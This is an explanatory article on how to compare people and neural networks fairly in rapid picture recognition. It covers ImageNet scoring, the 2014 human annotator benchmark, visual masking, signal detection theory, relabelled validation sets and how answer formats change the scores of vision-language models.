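# Comparing people and neural networks fairly on rapid picture recognition

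## How people and networks are tested on recognising pictures

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing a picture contains. Psychologists measure it in people, often with photographs shown for a fraction of a second. Computer scientists measure it in neural networks, which are programs that learn to label images from labelled examples. Both kinds of test give a percentage of correct answers, and researchers and textbook writers have compared the two percentages since networks became good at the task in the 2010s.

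In the standard computer test, a network shown a photograph of a whippet (a slender dog of the greyhound type) is right only if it ranks "whippet" above 999 other labels, 119 of which are other dog breeds. In a psychology laboratory, a person may see the same photograph for a tenth of a second and then choose among eight buttons, one of which stands for "dog". If the person gets nine in ten such pictures right and the network gets eight in ten, it is hard to say what the ten-point gap measures, because the person had an easier question but a worse look at each picture.

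Published work does mix formats in this way. *Semantic Apertures* (2026), a study of composite pictures in which other visual content competes with the object, gave people ten labels to choose from for each of 500 images, while its networks chose from the full 1,000 labels or from a list of 100. The paper points out this difference and adds a matched comparison on 498 of the images for vision-language models, which take in images and text and can answer questions about a picture.

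### ImageNet and its thousand labels

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs, arranged under nouns from WordNet, a database that orders English words by meaning. A yearly contest that began in 2010 used part of the collection, and ImageNet scores usually refer to that part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules. There are 1,000 classes. Entrants train their programs on roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs and can check them on 50,000 more, called validation images. The final test uses another 100,000, whose labels the organisers withhold. Every image has exactly one true label. No class contains another, so a whippet is labelled "whippet" and there is no broader "dog" class.

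Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supplied the labels. They saw candidate pictures with the definition of a single class and a link to Wikipedia, and marked whether each picture contained an example of that class. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for harder classes. For example, "Burmese cat" might need five votes and "cat" fewer. Russakovsky and colleagues later checked 1,500 test images by hand and found five wrong labels. The workers answered a yes-or-no question with reference material available, whereas a network has to choose among all 1,000 classes from the pixels alone.

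Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's highest-scoring label is the true one. The contest settled on a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which is the share of images for which the true label is not among the five the network returns. Five labels are allowed because each image has only one true label but may show several objects. A picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and a program that answers "apple" has made no real mistake. The organisers also tried a hierarchical measure, which penalises mistaking one breed of dog for another less than mistaking a dog for a container ship. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers kept only top-5 error. The entries were all programs, so this agreement doesn't show that the three measures would rank a person the same way.

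*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. It compares these figures with about 5% for a trained person and traces the word "super-human" to the 2015 result. *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a template for documenting AI tests, lists human performance as a ceiling of 94.9% top-5 accuracy, equivalent to 5.1% error. Neither human figure shows how long the person looked at each picture or how they kept track of 1,000 labels.

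### A trial in the laboratory

Psychologists control viewing conditions much more tightly. Klein, Brendel and Wichmann (2026), in *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing*, used a typical sequence, though faster than most. The observer sits in a dark cabin with their chin on a rest. A small square appears for 250 ms to fix their gaze, followed by the photograph for between 8.3 ms (a single screen frame) and 267 ms, and then a mask of grey noise for 200 ms. The observer then taps one of eight symbols on a touchscreen: airplane, boat, car, bike, elephant, bear, dog or bird. Chance accuracy is 12.5%, compared with 0.1% for a single guess on ImageNet.

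This trial has two time settings that are easy to confuse. Presentation time is how long the photograph stays in view. The response deadline is how long the observer has to answer, here 800 ms after the photograph disappears. An experimenter can set them independently, and both can lower the observer's score. Klein and colleagues repeated the trials at their two longest presentation times with a deadline of 1,500 ms, because some of the errors under the 800 ms deadline were random.

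A slow answer does not show that the person looked at the picture for long, or needed to. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) examines response times from CIFAR-10H, a set of 514,200 trials in which people clicked one of ten labels arranged around a picture. Typical times were one to two seconds, and fewer than 7% were under one second. The paper attributes perhaps a second of this to finding the right label and moving the mouse to it.

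Test results also depend on whether the pictures are labelled correctly. Klein and colleagues re-examined 788 photographs that at least one person had misclassified in earlier experiments and found that at least 74 had an ambiguous or faulty label. For their own set, they looked through about 8,000 pictures and removed such cases by hand.

### Why experimenters flash and mask the picture

When a person sees a picture, activity spreads from the eye through the early visual areas at the back of the brain to areas whose cells respond to particular kinds of object. Researchers call this single pass feedforward processing. Signals also travel back to earlier areas and sideways within each area, which researchers call recurrent processing. Most networks in these comparisons compute only forward, from pixels to labels. A fair comparison therefore needs human answers that depend on the forward pass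 alone, which researchers usually try to get by showing a picture briefly and then a mask.

Showing a picture briefly limits people to a single fixation. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, note that the eyes normally jump every 200 to 250 ms, so a picture that lasts 100 ms is gone before they can reach a second point. The paper calls recognition within one such fixation "core visual object recognition". The brain keeps processing a picture after it disappears, so the picture is followed by a mask, which triggers new signals that should disturb any processing still going on.

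The evidence that masks spare the forward pass is fairly good. *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* reviews recordings from single cells in monkeys' primary visual cortex, in which masks suppressed activity later than about 100 ms after the picture but generally left the earlier response alone. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, describes a go/no-go task in which participants responded as fast as they could to the letter P and did nothing for B or R. On some trials, the P appeared for 26 ms and then a B or R replaced it for another 26 ms. On these trials, participants were aware only of the second letter. Yet for the first 25 to 30 ms after their responses began to distinguish targets from distractors, they responded to the masked P just as they did to an unmasked one. *The Fastest Saccadic Responses Escape Visual Masking*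 reports a similar result for eye movements.

This protection applies only to the fastest responses. In VanRullen's experiment, the mask had begun to affect behaviour by about 315 ms, and after 415 ms responses followed what participants consciously saw. Klein and colleagues' observers took a median of 694 ms to tap one of eight symbols. The tasks and movements differ, but an accuracy score averaged over all responses mostly reflects answers given well after the period when the argument is strong.

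Researchers also disagree about what a mask does. *Beyond core object recognition* lists three accounts. In the first, the mask blocks signals returning from higher areas. In the second, it inhibits the response to the target through neighbouring cells. In the third, which is purely feedforward, signals from the mask travel through a fast channel and overtake the target's signals in a slower one. If so, the mask disrupts the feedforward pass it is meant to isolate. Recurrent signals also begin early. *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* describes recordings of the brain's magnetic fields on trials in which people recognised the target despite the mask. Activity in primary visual cortex changed between 100 and 120 ms after the picture appeared, which fits feedback from higher areas.

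In *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream*, Xie, Singer and colleagues (2025) compared masks shown 17 ms and 600 ms after the picture. People were right about 79% of the time with the early mask and 88% with the late one, where guessing gives 50%. Patterns of brain activity differed between the two conditions from roughly 100 ms on. Xie and colleagues interpret this difference as the contribution of recurrent processing, but say that recurrent and feedforward activity soon overlap in space and time, which makes them hard to separate.

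Researchers differ in how cautiously they describe the processing involved in rapid categorisation. *How Deep is the Feature Analysis underlying Rapid Visual Categorization?* (2016) says that it "is assumed to involve" a single forward sweep, and that wording is about right. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (2017), which gave people 100 ms to classify distorted images, makes the stronger claim that such a short display allows neither eye movements nor other higher-level visual processes. The claim about eye movements is safe, but the claim about other processes is hard to reconcile with feedback at 100 to 120 ms. Klein and colleagues do not claim to have excluded recurrent processing. They estimated that up to about 200 ms remained for it after subtracting the 367 ms that observers needed just to hit a highlighted button and another 100 ms for signals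 to reach the object-selective areas.

A standard network receives the whole image as an array of numbers and passes it forward once. It has no presentation time to adjust, and a mask after the picture would be just another picture. Varying the viewing time therefore changes only the human score, so the experimenter's choice of presentation time partly determines whether people or the network score higher. Some networks do have internal loops, and *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* compares the time such a model uses with human response times.

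Short viewing times can affect the choice of pictures. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* used an easier set of images than earlier work so that people could still recognise them at 100 ms. According to the paper, this also made the task much easier for the networks, which may have recognised some classes by colour alone.

### What the answer format does to a score

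Signal detection theory, a model of decisions based on noisy evidence, can be used to calculate the effect of the number of options, at least in an idealised case. In the standard version, which Landy gives in *Signal Detection Theory*, the observer's evidence on each trial is a single number. This number varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, and its average is higher when the target is present than when it is absent. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the two averages divided by the spread of the curves. An observer with a d′ of 0 cannot tell target from non-target, while at a d′ of 3 the curves barely overlap.

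In a yes-or-no task the observer says "yes" when the evidence passes some criterion. If targets appear on half the trials and the two kinds of error matter equally, the best criterion lies halfway between the curves, at d′/2. The share of correct answers is then

P(correct) = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of x. The word for such an observer is unbiased, and the condition matters. The University of Birmingham's *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of course notes, works through two observers who are both right 80% of the time. One finds 80% of the targets and raises a false alarm on 20% of the other trials, for a d′ of 1.68. The other finds 98% and raises false alarms on 38%, for a d′ of 2.36. The second observer separates targets from non-targets better and throws the advantage away by saying "yes" too often.

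With m options, each option gets its own number and the observer picks the largest. Suppose the right option happens to reach the value z. Any one wrong option falls below z with probability Φ(z), so all m − 1 of them do so with probability Φ(z) multiplied by itself m − 1 times. Averaging over the values that the right option can take gives the formula that Hacker and Ratcliff (1979), in *A revised table of d' for M-alternative forced choice*, evaluated for up to 1,000 options:

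P(correct) = ∫ φ(z − d′) Φ(z)^(m−1) dz

Here φ is the height of the bell curve and the integral runs over all values of z. Numerical integration for an observer with d′ = 3 gives these scores:

| Answer format | Chance level | Correct at d′ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, unbiased | 50% | 93% |
| 2 options | 50% | 98% |
| 8 options | 12.5% | 92% |
| 10 options | 10% | 90% |
| 100 options | 1% | 68% |
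| 1,000 options | 0.1% | 41% |
| 1,000 options, five guesses | 0.5% | 65% |

Every row describes the same observer with the same evidence. The yes-or-no and two-option tasks have the same chance level, but the observer scores higher with two options because there are two pieces of evidence to compare instead of one. The score drops at the bottom of the table because there are so many wrong options. *Probability of being correct with 1 of M orthogonal signals* (Green and Dai, 1991) approximates this score by comparing the right option with only the strongest wrong one. Among 999 wrong options, the strongest averages about 3.24, slightly more than the right option's 3, so it exceeds the right option more often than not. The approximation also gives a score of 41%.

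Using the formula to calculate d′ from accuracy can reverse a ranking based on accuracy alone. A person who scores 90% with ten options has a d′ of 2.98, according to Hacker and Ratcliff's table. A network that scores 60% with 1,000 options has a d′ of 3.5. The network's accuracy is thirty percentage points lower, but if the model holds, the network is somewhat better at telling the labels apart.

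Hacker and Ratcliff's model does not quite fit pictures of objects. It assumes that the noise distributions are "identical and independent", meaning that every wrong option is equally tempting and that the evidence for one is unrelated to the evidence for the others. But a whippet looks much like a greyhound, and whatever makes a photograph look like one slender dog tends to make it look like several. Adding 500 kinds of vehicle and furniture to the list of options would hardly make the whippet harder to identify, while adding one more slender dog might. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog because its organisers added 90 of those classes for 2012 to test fine distinctions. The formula may therefore overestimate accuracy for a dog and underestimate it for an object with no similar options on the list. It shows how large the effect of the format can be, but it cannot be used to convert an ImageNet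 score into an eight-button score.

### Which labels, and how long they take to use

Psychologists classify labels by how specific they are. The basic level is the everyday name that comes to mind first, such as "bird". "Animal" is broader, or superordinate, and "robin" is narrower, or subordinate. People answer fastest at the basic level, which is why Klein and colleagues grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into eight basic ones. Much of ImageNet lies below that level, where a person may see a dog perfectly well but mislabel it because they don't know the name of the breed.

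Experimenters can restrict a network to the shorter list of answers that people choose from. Klein and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each of their eight categories, so that the dog breeds together gave one value for "dog". *Improving action classification with brain-inspired deep networks* (2025) used a simpler method with networks trained to tell apart 121 human actions. People had five choices per video, so the researchers took the network's highest score among those five. Giving people the long list instead is difficult because of the time they need to answer.

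The time to select a response grows with the logarithm of the number of equally likely alternatives, according to *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005). This relationship is called Hick's law, after the psychologist W. E. Hick, who described it in 1952. Each doubling of the options adds about the same delay. Going from two options to eight is two doublings, and going from eight to 1,000 is nearly seven more, though the law may not hold that far because it fits less well after practice and with very long lists. Eye movements are an exception, since Berryhill and colleagues cite work in which the time to start one did not depend on the number of possible targets.

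The law means that the number of labels and the response deadline have to be chosen together. People took about 450 ms to answer by lifting a finger in an earlier yes-or-no experiment with animal pictures, and 694 ms in Klein and colleagues' eight-way task. The mask and the different movement explain some of the difference, but Klein and colleagues attribute part of it to the extra options, because choosing among them takes time even after visual processing has finished. They had cut their categories from the 16 used in earlier studies to eight because they thought 16 were too many for people to answer at that speed. If an experimenter added categories but kept the 800 ms deadline, people would give more wrong answers even though they saw the pictures equally well. A standard network computes all its scores in the same single pass, whether the experimenter uses eight of them or a thousand.

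## A trained person against networks on 1,000 ImageNet labels

The human score most often compared with networks' ImageNet scores, a top-5 error of 5.1%, comes from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues measured it in 2014 for their paper on the ImageNet contest. The person chose from the same 1,000 labels as the networks, but had practised beforehand, had example pictures for every label and could view each photograph without a time limit.

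### The 2014 test

Karpathy, one of the paper's authors, wrote a web page for the test. It showed each photograph beside a list of the 1,000 categories. The list followed the ImageNet hierarchy, so related categories such as motor vehicles were grouped together, and each name had 13 training photographs from its category next to it. The person scrolled through the list or searched it by typing, then clicked on five categories. This took about a minute per image on average, so 1,500 images would take about 25 hours. Some images took only moments, but identifying a breed of dog or a species of bird or monkey could take several minutes.

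Russakovsky and colleagues found the task extremely hard for people who had not practised. Their most common mistake was failing to consider the right label because they didn't know it was on the list. The researchers therefore relied on two people who had learned much of the list by labelling practice images. They call these two "expert annotators", though their expertise was in ImageNet's categories, not in dogs or birds. Both then labelled images from the contest's test set, and the researchers compared their answers with those of GoogLeNet, the Google network that had won the 2014 contest.

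| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Practice images | 500 | 100 |
| Test images | 1,500 | 258 |
| Person's top-5 error | 5.1% | 12.0% |
| GoogLeNet's top-5 error on the same images | 6.8% | 5.8% |

Annotator 1 made 76 errors and GoogLeNet made 102, and only 30 images were missed by both. According to the paper's test, a lead this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time if the two were equally good. That test treats the scores as if they came from separate sets of images. A paired test, which uses only the 118 images that one of them got right and the other got wrong, gives a probability of about 0.8%. Annotator 1 was very probably better than GoogLeNet at this task. But Annotator 2 made twice as many errors as the network, and the two people differed by four times as much as Annotator 1 and GoogLeNet did. Two people are too few to show how well a typical trained person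 would score.

Both people labelled the same 204 images. Russakovsky and colleagues used these to estimate the error of an "optimistic" human annotator, who is counted as right whenever at least one of the two people is right. This combined annotator got five images wrong (2.4%), while GoogLeNet got ten wrong (4.9%). The researchers thought two of the five had faulty labels. The comparison favours the people, because together they had up to ten guesses per image against the network's five, and nobody had to decide which person to believe. Annotator 1 alone made 11 errors on these images, one more than the network.

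### How one score became "human level"

In early 2015, He, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the contest's full test set. Their paper, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers: Surpassing Human-Level Performance on ImageNet Classification*, used Annotator 1's 5.1% error as the human level.

The lead is 0.16 points, or about two images in 1,500. Annotator 1's score comes from a sample of 1,500 images and has a 95% margin of error of roughly 1.1 points either way, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable. The 4.94% also came from combining the answers of six networks. The team's best single network had an error of 5.71%, slightly worse than Annotator 1's.

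Kaiming He and colleagues explained where the human figure came from, including the 13 example pictures, and warned that their result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". Their network could name a coucal, a komondor and a yellow lady's slipper, which most people would recognise only as a bird, a dog and a flower. It did much worse on some ordinary things, missing "letter opener" in 49% of cases and "spotlight" in 38%. On the 20 everyday categories of Pascal VOC, an older test set, networks of the time still made mistakes that people would easily avoid.

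Other writers used the result as a milestone. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, a timeline from the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa estimates that AI went from beginner to superhuman level in 2012–2015. The end date depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. GoogLeNet had already beaten Annotator 2 in 2014, but no contest winner beat the "optimistic" pair's 2.4% error until 2017, when the winning error fell to 2.25%.

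### Vision, knowledge of breeds or memory for a list

Russakovsky and colleagues went through the errors of Annotator 1 and GoogLeNet by hand and sorted them by cause. The table gives the main causes. The others include wrong labels on a handful of images and some rarer problems, such as extreme close-ups.

| Cause of error | Annotator 1 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing similar classes, mostly animals | 28 (37%) | 7 (7%) |
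| Not knowing that the label existed | 18 (24%) | – |
| Several objects in the picture | 12 (16%) | 24 (24%) |
| Too few example pictures | 4 (5%) | – |
| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 (21%) |
| Photo filter that changes colour or contrast | 0 | 13 (13%) |
| Drawing, toy, statue or similar | 0 | 6 (6%) |

The first two rows account for 46 of Annotator 1's 76 errors. In those cases, Annotator 1 could generally see the animal or object well enough but did not know the breed or did not think of the label. Errors from a shortage of examples also reflect missing knowledge, since someone who sees 13 black Kelpies (an Australian sheepdog) beside the name may reject the label for a brown one. If Annotator 1 had known every breed and every label, the error would have been about 2%, though even a specialist would probably miss some of the breeds. GoogLeNet's errors look much more like failures of vision.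 It missed a pair of sunglasses on a standing person and an ant on a stem, and Annotator 1 made no errors of that kind.

The test largely measured the person's knowledge of breeds and memory for the list of labels. The network had learned both from its training images. Russakovsky and colleagues expected practice to reduce the memory errors and specialists in dogs or birds to make fewer errors from lack of knowledge.

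A later study, *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), removed most of the memory load. The researchers considered it infeasible for untrained workers to choose among 1,000 labels, so they built a short list for each of 10,000 images. They pooled the original label with the top five predictions of ten networks, which gave about 14 labels per image. One group of workers judged each label separately, and the researchers kept those that many workers accepted, typically fewer than five. A second group then picked the main object's label from this list. Their choice matched the ImageNet label on only about 80% of images.

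Some of that 20% disagreement is again about breeds, since ImageNet has 24 kinds of terrier. Much of the rest comes from how the images were labeled. More than a fifth of the images showed objects from several ImageNet classes, and for 650 of these 2,156 images, most workers chose a main object other than the labeled one. Each label came from the search term used to find the photograph, and the workers who originally checked it only had to confirm that such an object was present.

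Networks did better than people at guessing which object the label referred to. Tsipras and colleagues give the example of the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Photographs with this label often show a military uniform more prominently, and workers chose the uniform, while networks still answered "pickelhaube". The researchers suggest that networks learn that pictures of the helmet tend to contain uniforms, but pictures of uniforms seldom contain the helmet. Learning this pattern raises a network's score, but a person can't work it out from the picture alone.

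### Five trained people and several right answers

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, ran a larger human test and changed the scoring. Each person or network gave one answer per image, which counted as right if it matched any valid label. To find the valid labels, three of the researchers reviewed all 182,597 different first guesses that 72 networks made on about 40,000 images. They found more than one valid label on 18.2% of the images from ImageNet's validation set.

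Top-5 error also allows for pictures with several objects, but it is too lenient with similar classes. ImageNet has five kinds of turtle, so anyone who recognises a turtle can list all five and be certain of including the right one. Under the new measure, an answer can name any object in the picture, but it must still give the right kind of turtle.

Five of the paper's authors took the test. Their training addressed the three human weaknesses that the 2014 test had exposed. To tell similar classes apart, they practised on sets of terriers, monkeys or insects with immediate feedback, wrote a 400-page guide and consulted a judge of dog shows. To help with forgotten labels, they had a page where they could search the categories or explore them as a diagram. They could also look at 100 example pictures per class instead of 13. They then labelled 1,000 images from the validation set and 1,000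 from ImageNetV2, a set that other researchers had collected by closely following ImageNet's original procedure.

The best network in the comparison was FixRes, whose training included a billion Instagram images. The table shows the range of the five people's scores.

| Images | Five people | FixRes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, all classes | 91.9–97.3% | 95.5% |
| ImageNet, without dogs | 94.2–98.7% | 96.0% |
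| ImageNet, objects only | 97.0–99.1% | 95.0% |
| ImageNetV2, all classes | 91.1–96.7% | 89.6% |
| ImageNetV2, without dogs | 93.4–98.6% | 90.1% |
| ImageNetV2, objects only | 96.7–99.8% | 89.1% |

On the original images, the network outscored two of the five people. The other three outscored the network, the best of them significantly. All five people beat it on the 590 classes of inanimate objects, where knowledge of species is no help. Of the ten images that every person got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey. Of the 27 images that every network got wrong, 19 showed objects. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of classes, and ImageNet's 118 dog breeds (by this paper's count) favour the network.

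People also scored almost the same on the original images and the new photographs in ImageNetV2, whereas FixRes scored nearly six points lower on the new ones. The most likely explanation is that the network's score on the original set depends partly on features peculiar to those images. If so, testing on the original set makes networks look better relative to people than they are.

Shankar and colleagues also revisited the 2015 claim that networks had passed people, which was several years early by their measure. Their five people scored 3 to 9 points above the networks of early 2015 when each had one guess per image and any of the image's valid labels counted as correct.

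The people's scores need some caution. Three of the five had helped to decide which labels were valid, and after the test all five reviewed the new answers, though they could not see which were their own. The researchers waited six months before the training to let memories fade. The two people who had not helped with the labels before the test scored 95.7% and 97.3% on the original images, so memory of the answers is unlikely to explain the result.

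The scores also don't measure quick recognition, because people could take as long as they wanted. The median time was 26 seconds per image, and one image took 40 minutes. About three-quarters of the images had a median time of a minute or less across the five people. For the images in this group that came from the original set, people scored between 97.6% and 99.5%, and FixRes scored 96.2%.

The best networks have since reached about the accuracy of the best person tested in 2020. Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) report in *When does dough become a bagel?* that these networks exceeded 97% on a set of ImageNet images with several valid labels. When the researchers reviewed the remaining mistakes, they found that nearly half were acceptable answers. Another 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer, so a network can match a person's accuracy and still make errors that the person would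 not.

### New labels for the whole validation set

In 2026 a group in Prague released ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Seven trained annotators labelled the images. The researchers divided the 1,000 classes into 97 groups by their position in the WordNet hierarchy, with a median of seven classes per group. This spared annotators from having to keep the full list in mind, which had hampered the annotators of 2014. It also made it more likely that classes which people confuse, or which often appear in the same photograph, would go to the same annotator. Before labelling a group, the annotator studied its pictures and wrote down what each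 class actually contained, because names and contents often differ. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains tabby cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. Annotators could still assign labels from outside their group, and the software suggested 20 candidate labels per image, along with example pictures.

The 12% is far higher than the 0.3% that Russakovsky and colleagues found when they checked the test images in 2014. Different images may explain a little of this, but the standard of checking probably explains more. One snake in the validation set was labelled "Saharan horned viper". The new annotators traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and corrected the label to "sidewinder", an American species that looks nearly identical. An annotator with only 13 example pictures could not have discovered this. Annotator 1's examples also came from ImageNet, so they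 showed how the dataset used each name, mistakes included. The 5.1% is therefore best read as a rate of disagreement with ImageNet's labels. If the test set's label error rate is anything like the validation set's, the 0.16-point gap between He and colleagues' networks and Annotator 1 cannot show which of them recognised more objects correctly.

The 12% figure is uncertain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared ReImageNet with ReaL, an earlier relabelling of the same images. Excluding images on which ReImageNet's annotators were unsure, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong according to ReImageNet and 15.7% according to ReaL. The two agreed on whether the original label was right for only 86% of images. Estimates of the share of images with several valid labels vary even more, from 11% to 33%, because they depend on how small an object the annotators count.

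Guo also examined the 1,892 validation images that 66 networks trained on ImageNet labels all get wrong. Excluding undecided cases, 61% have a wrong label, 26% have a correct label but show several labelled objects, and only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object. Researchers who test people on the images that are hardest for networks will therefore use mostly faulty labels and mark correct answers wrong, unless they check the labels first.

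New labels change the scores of some systems much more than others. Volkov and colleagues rescored ten models on the images that contain at least one ImageNet class, accepting any valid label. Networks trained on ImageNet's own labels gained at most 1.2 points, and the best of them, EVA-02, stayed at about 91%. Vision-language models gained five to six points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from 72.5% to 77.6%, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL from 71.0% to 77.0%. Some of this gain comes from accepting more answers.

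The rest probably reflects how the networks learned. A network trained on ImageNet also learns the dataset's labeling mistakes, and scoring it against the original labels rewards it for repeating them. On single-object images whose original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 gave the right label 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%. A person who has not studied ImageNet is in the same position as GPT-5.4 and would presumably gain from the new labels too, but nobody has repeated the human test with those labels.

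### Vision-language models with four options, 1,000 options or none

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models on the same ImageNet pictures with three versions of the question. In the multiple-choice version, the model saw four names, one of them correct. In the second version, its instructions listed all 1,000 names. In the third, open naming, the model saw a few sample answers that showed how specific to be and then named the object freely. Software converted its answer to the ImageNet name with the closest meaning.

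For GPT-4o, OpenAI's model from 2024, the researchers compared the versions with a fixed list on 625 images, one from each of 625 classes. These are its scores against the original labels:

| Options | GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| 4, with wrong options drawn at random | 99.6% |
| 4, with wrong options that a network often confuses with the right one | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 | 74.7% |

The same model can look nearly perfect or fall far short of the best networks, depending on the list of options. Its scores on the two four-option tests differ by nine points because of the choice of wrong options, even though the chance level is the same. The formula for equally tempting options cannot account for this difference. For 1,000 options, it predicts a score of a little over 80% from the first test and about 25% from the second.

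The near-perfect score also counts some wrong labels as correct. The researchers judged the original label wrong on 55 of the 625 images that did show an ImageNet class other than the labelled one. When the alternatives were random, GPT-4o chose the wrong original label on nearly all of these, presumably because the other three options fitted even less. Against the corrected labels, its overall score was 91%. People would probably also choose by elimination, so a high score on a short list does not show that a person or model would have given those names unprompted.

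Kisel and colleagues tested models on 31,250 images, again with the original labels, and found that open naming was harder than choosing from the full list for some models and easier for others. When given the list, a model sometimes answered with a name that was not on it, despite its instructions. Strict scoring counts these answers as wrong. The researchers' alternative converts each one to the closest listed name, as in open naming.

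| Model | 1,000 names, strict | 1,000 names, converted | Open naming | Answers not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 76.4% | 70.9% | 5.3% |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1% | 64.3% | 59.2% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9% | 66.7% | 68.7% | 10.5% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4% | 52.7% | 62.0% | 26.8% |

With strict scoring, InternVL3.5 leads LLaVA-OneVision by 21 points, but in open naming it trails by three. Much of LLaVA-OneVision's low strict score comes from giving names that weren't on the list, which it did for more than a quarter of the images. Those answers are failures to follow instructions and are weak evidence of how well the model recognizes images.

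The format also affects the comparison in ReImageNet. Volkov and colleagues scored GPT-5.4 and the other vision-language models by open naming, while EVA-02 and similar networks chose from the 1,000 classes. With the new labels, EVA-02 leads GPT-5.4 by about 14 points. GPT-4o scored four to six points lower with open naming than with the full list of classes, so part of EVA-02's lead may come from the format. But GPT-5.4 might instead score higher with open naming, as Qwen3-VL did. Only a test of GPT-5.4 with the full list would show which is true.

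## Is there an animal? One yes-or-no question for people and networks

People do not need to study a list of breeds to say whether a photograph contains an animal. A network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet labels can answer the same question, because its labels divide into animals and everything else. If half the pictures contain an animal, guessing would score 50% on average for both. Psychologists have used this question since 1996 to measure how quickly people recognise things, and later researchers used it to test networks. The question removes most of the memory load that hampered people on ImageNet, but scores still depend heavily on other details of the test. In the main experiments people scored between 77% and 96%, while a network called VGG16 scored about 95% on two different sets of pictures.

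### Recognising an animal after 20 ms

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed people photographs they had never seen before, for 20 ms each. In this go/no-go task, participants held down a mouse button and released it as fast as they could only if they saw an animal. According to a seminar handout with the same title (Schum, 2006), fifteen people did at least 700 trials each with colour photographs, and animals were as likely to appear as not. Participants were right 94% of the time and released the button after a median of 445 ms.

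That time includes the movement of the hand, so Thorpe and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the scalp. From about 150 ms after the picture appeared, the signal over the front of the head was more negative on trials without an animal than on trials with one. The brain had therefore begun to tell the two kinds of picture apart by then. According to Schum, preparation of the hand movement is unlikely to explain this result, because the timing of the difference did not correlate with reaction times and movement-related activity starts later, at 300 to 400 ms.

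Many researchers took the 150 ms as evidence for feedforward processing. Fabre-Thorpe (2011) explains why in *The characteristics and limits of rapid visual categorization*. Signals have to pass through a series of visual areas, each with more than one layer of connections between cells, and they travel slowly between areas. This leaves little time for signals to return to earlier stages. The limit also seems hard to lower. People who practised on the same photographs every day for three weeks got faster on difficult pictures, but their quickest responses did not improve.

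As with masking, the argument applies only to the fastest responses, not to the 94% score. Thorpe and colleagues used no mask, and most of their participants took far longer to respond than the 250 to 290 ms that Fabre-Thorpe gives for the earliest reliable responses.

### How the distractors change the question

Distractors, the pictures without a target, can matter as much as the question. In *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Macé, Joubert and colleagues (2009) asked people to look for any animal in some blocks of trials and for a bird in others. A second experiment used dogs instead of birds. Each picture appeared for 26 ms without a mask. The same bird photographs appeared in the "animal" and "bird" blocks, but for different participants, so easier pictures could not explain a difference between the two.

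People took 394 ms on average to respond to an animal and 434 ms to respond to a bird. In the dog experiment, they took 386 ms for an animal and 452 ms for a dog. So the narrower question took about 40 to 65 ms longer. Accuracy hardly changed for birds, but it fell from 95.5% to 92.6% for dogs.

This result seems to contradict the usual finding that people are fastest with everyday names such as "bird". Macé and colleagues point out that most earlier experiments involved words. Participants named an object or checked it against a written category, typically taking 600 to 1,000 ms. The word "bird" may come to mind sooner than "animal", even if the visual evidence for an animal is available first. Which category is faster therefore depends on whether participants have to give a name or make a quick hand movement.

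Half of the distractors in the bird and dog blocks were other animals, and these caused at least 90% of the false alarms. The animals that caused errors differed by target. People looking for dogs responded to 38.5% of the bears, while people looking for birds responded to only 6%. Insects and sea animals caused many errors in the bird task but few in the dog task.

Macé and colleagues then varied the distractors while keeping the question the same. Fourteen people looked for dogs in blocks where none, half or all of the distractors were other animals. The last column below gives d′, calculated from the group's hit and false-alarm rates.

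| Distractors | Correct | Mean response time | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other animals | 96.4% | 391 ms | 3.6 |
| Half other animals | 92.3% | 459 ms | 2.9 |
| All other animals | 90.1% | 478 ms | 2.6 |

When the distractors included no other animals, people found dogs as quickly as they found animals in general, in 395 ms. They could do the task by responding to any sign of an animal, such as fur or a pair of eyes. Once other animals were added to the distractors, people still found at least 94% of the dogs, but false alarms rose from 3% to 11% and then 14%.

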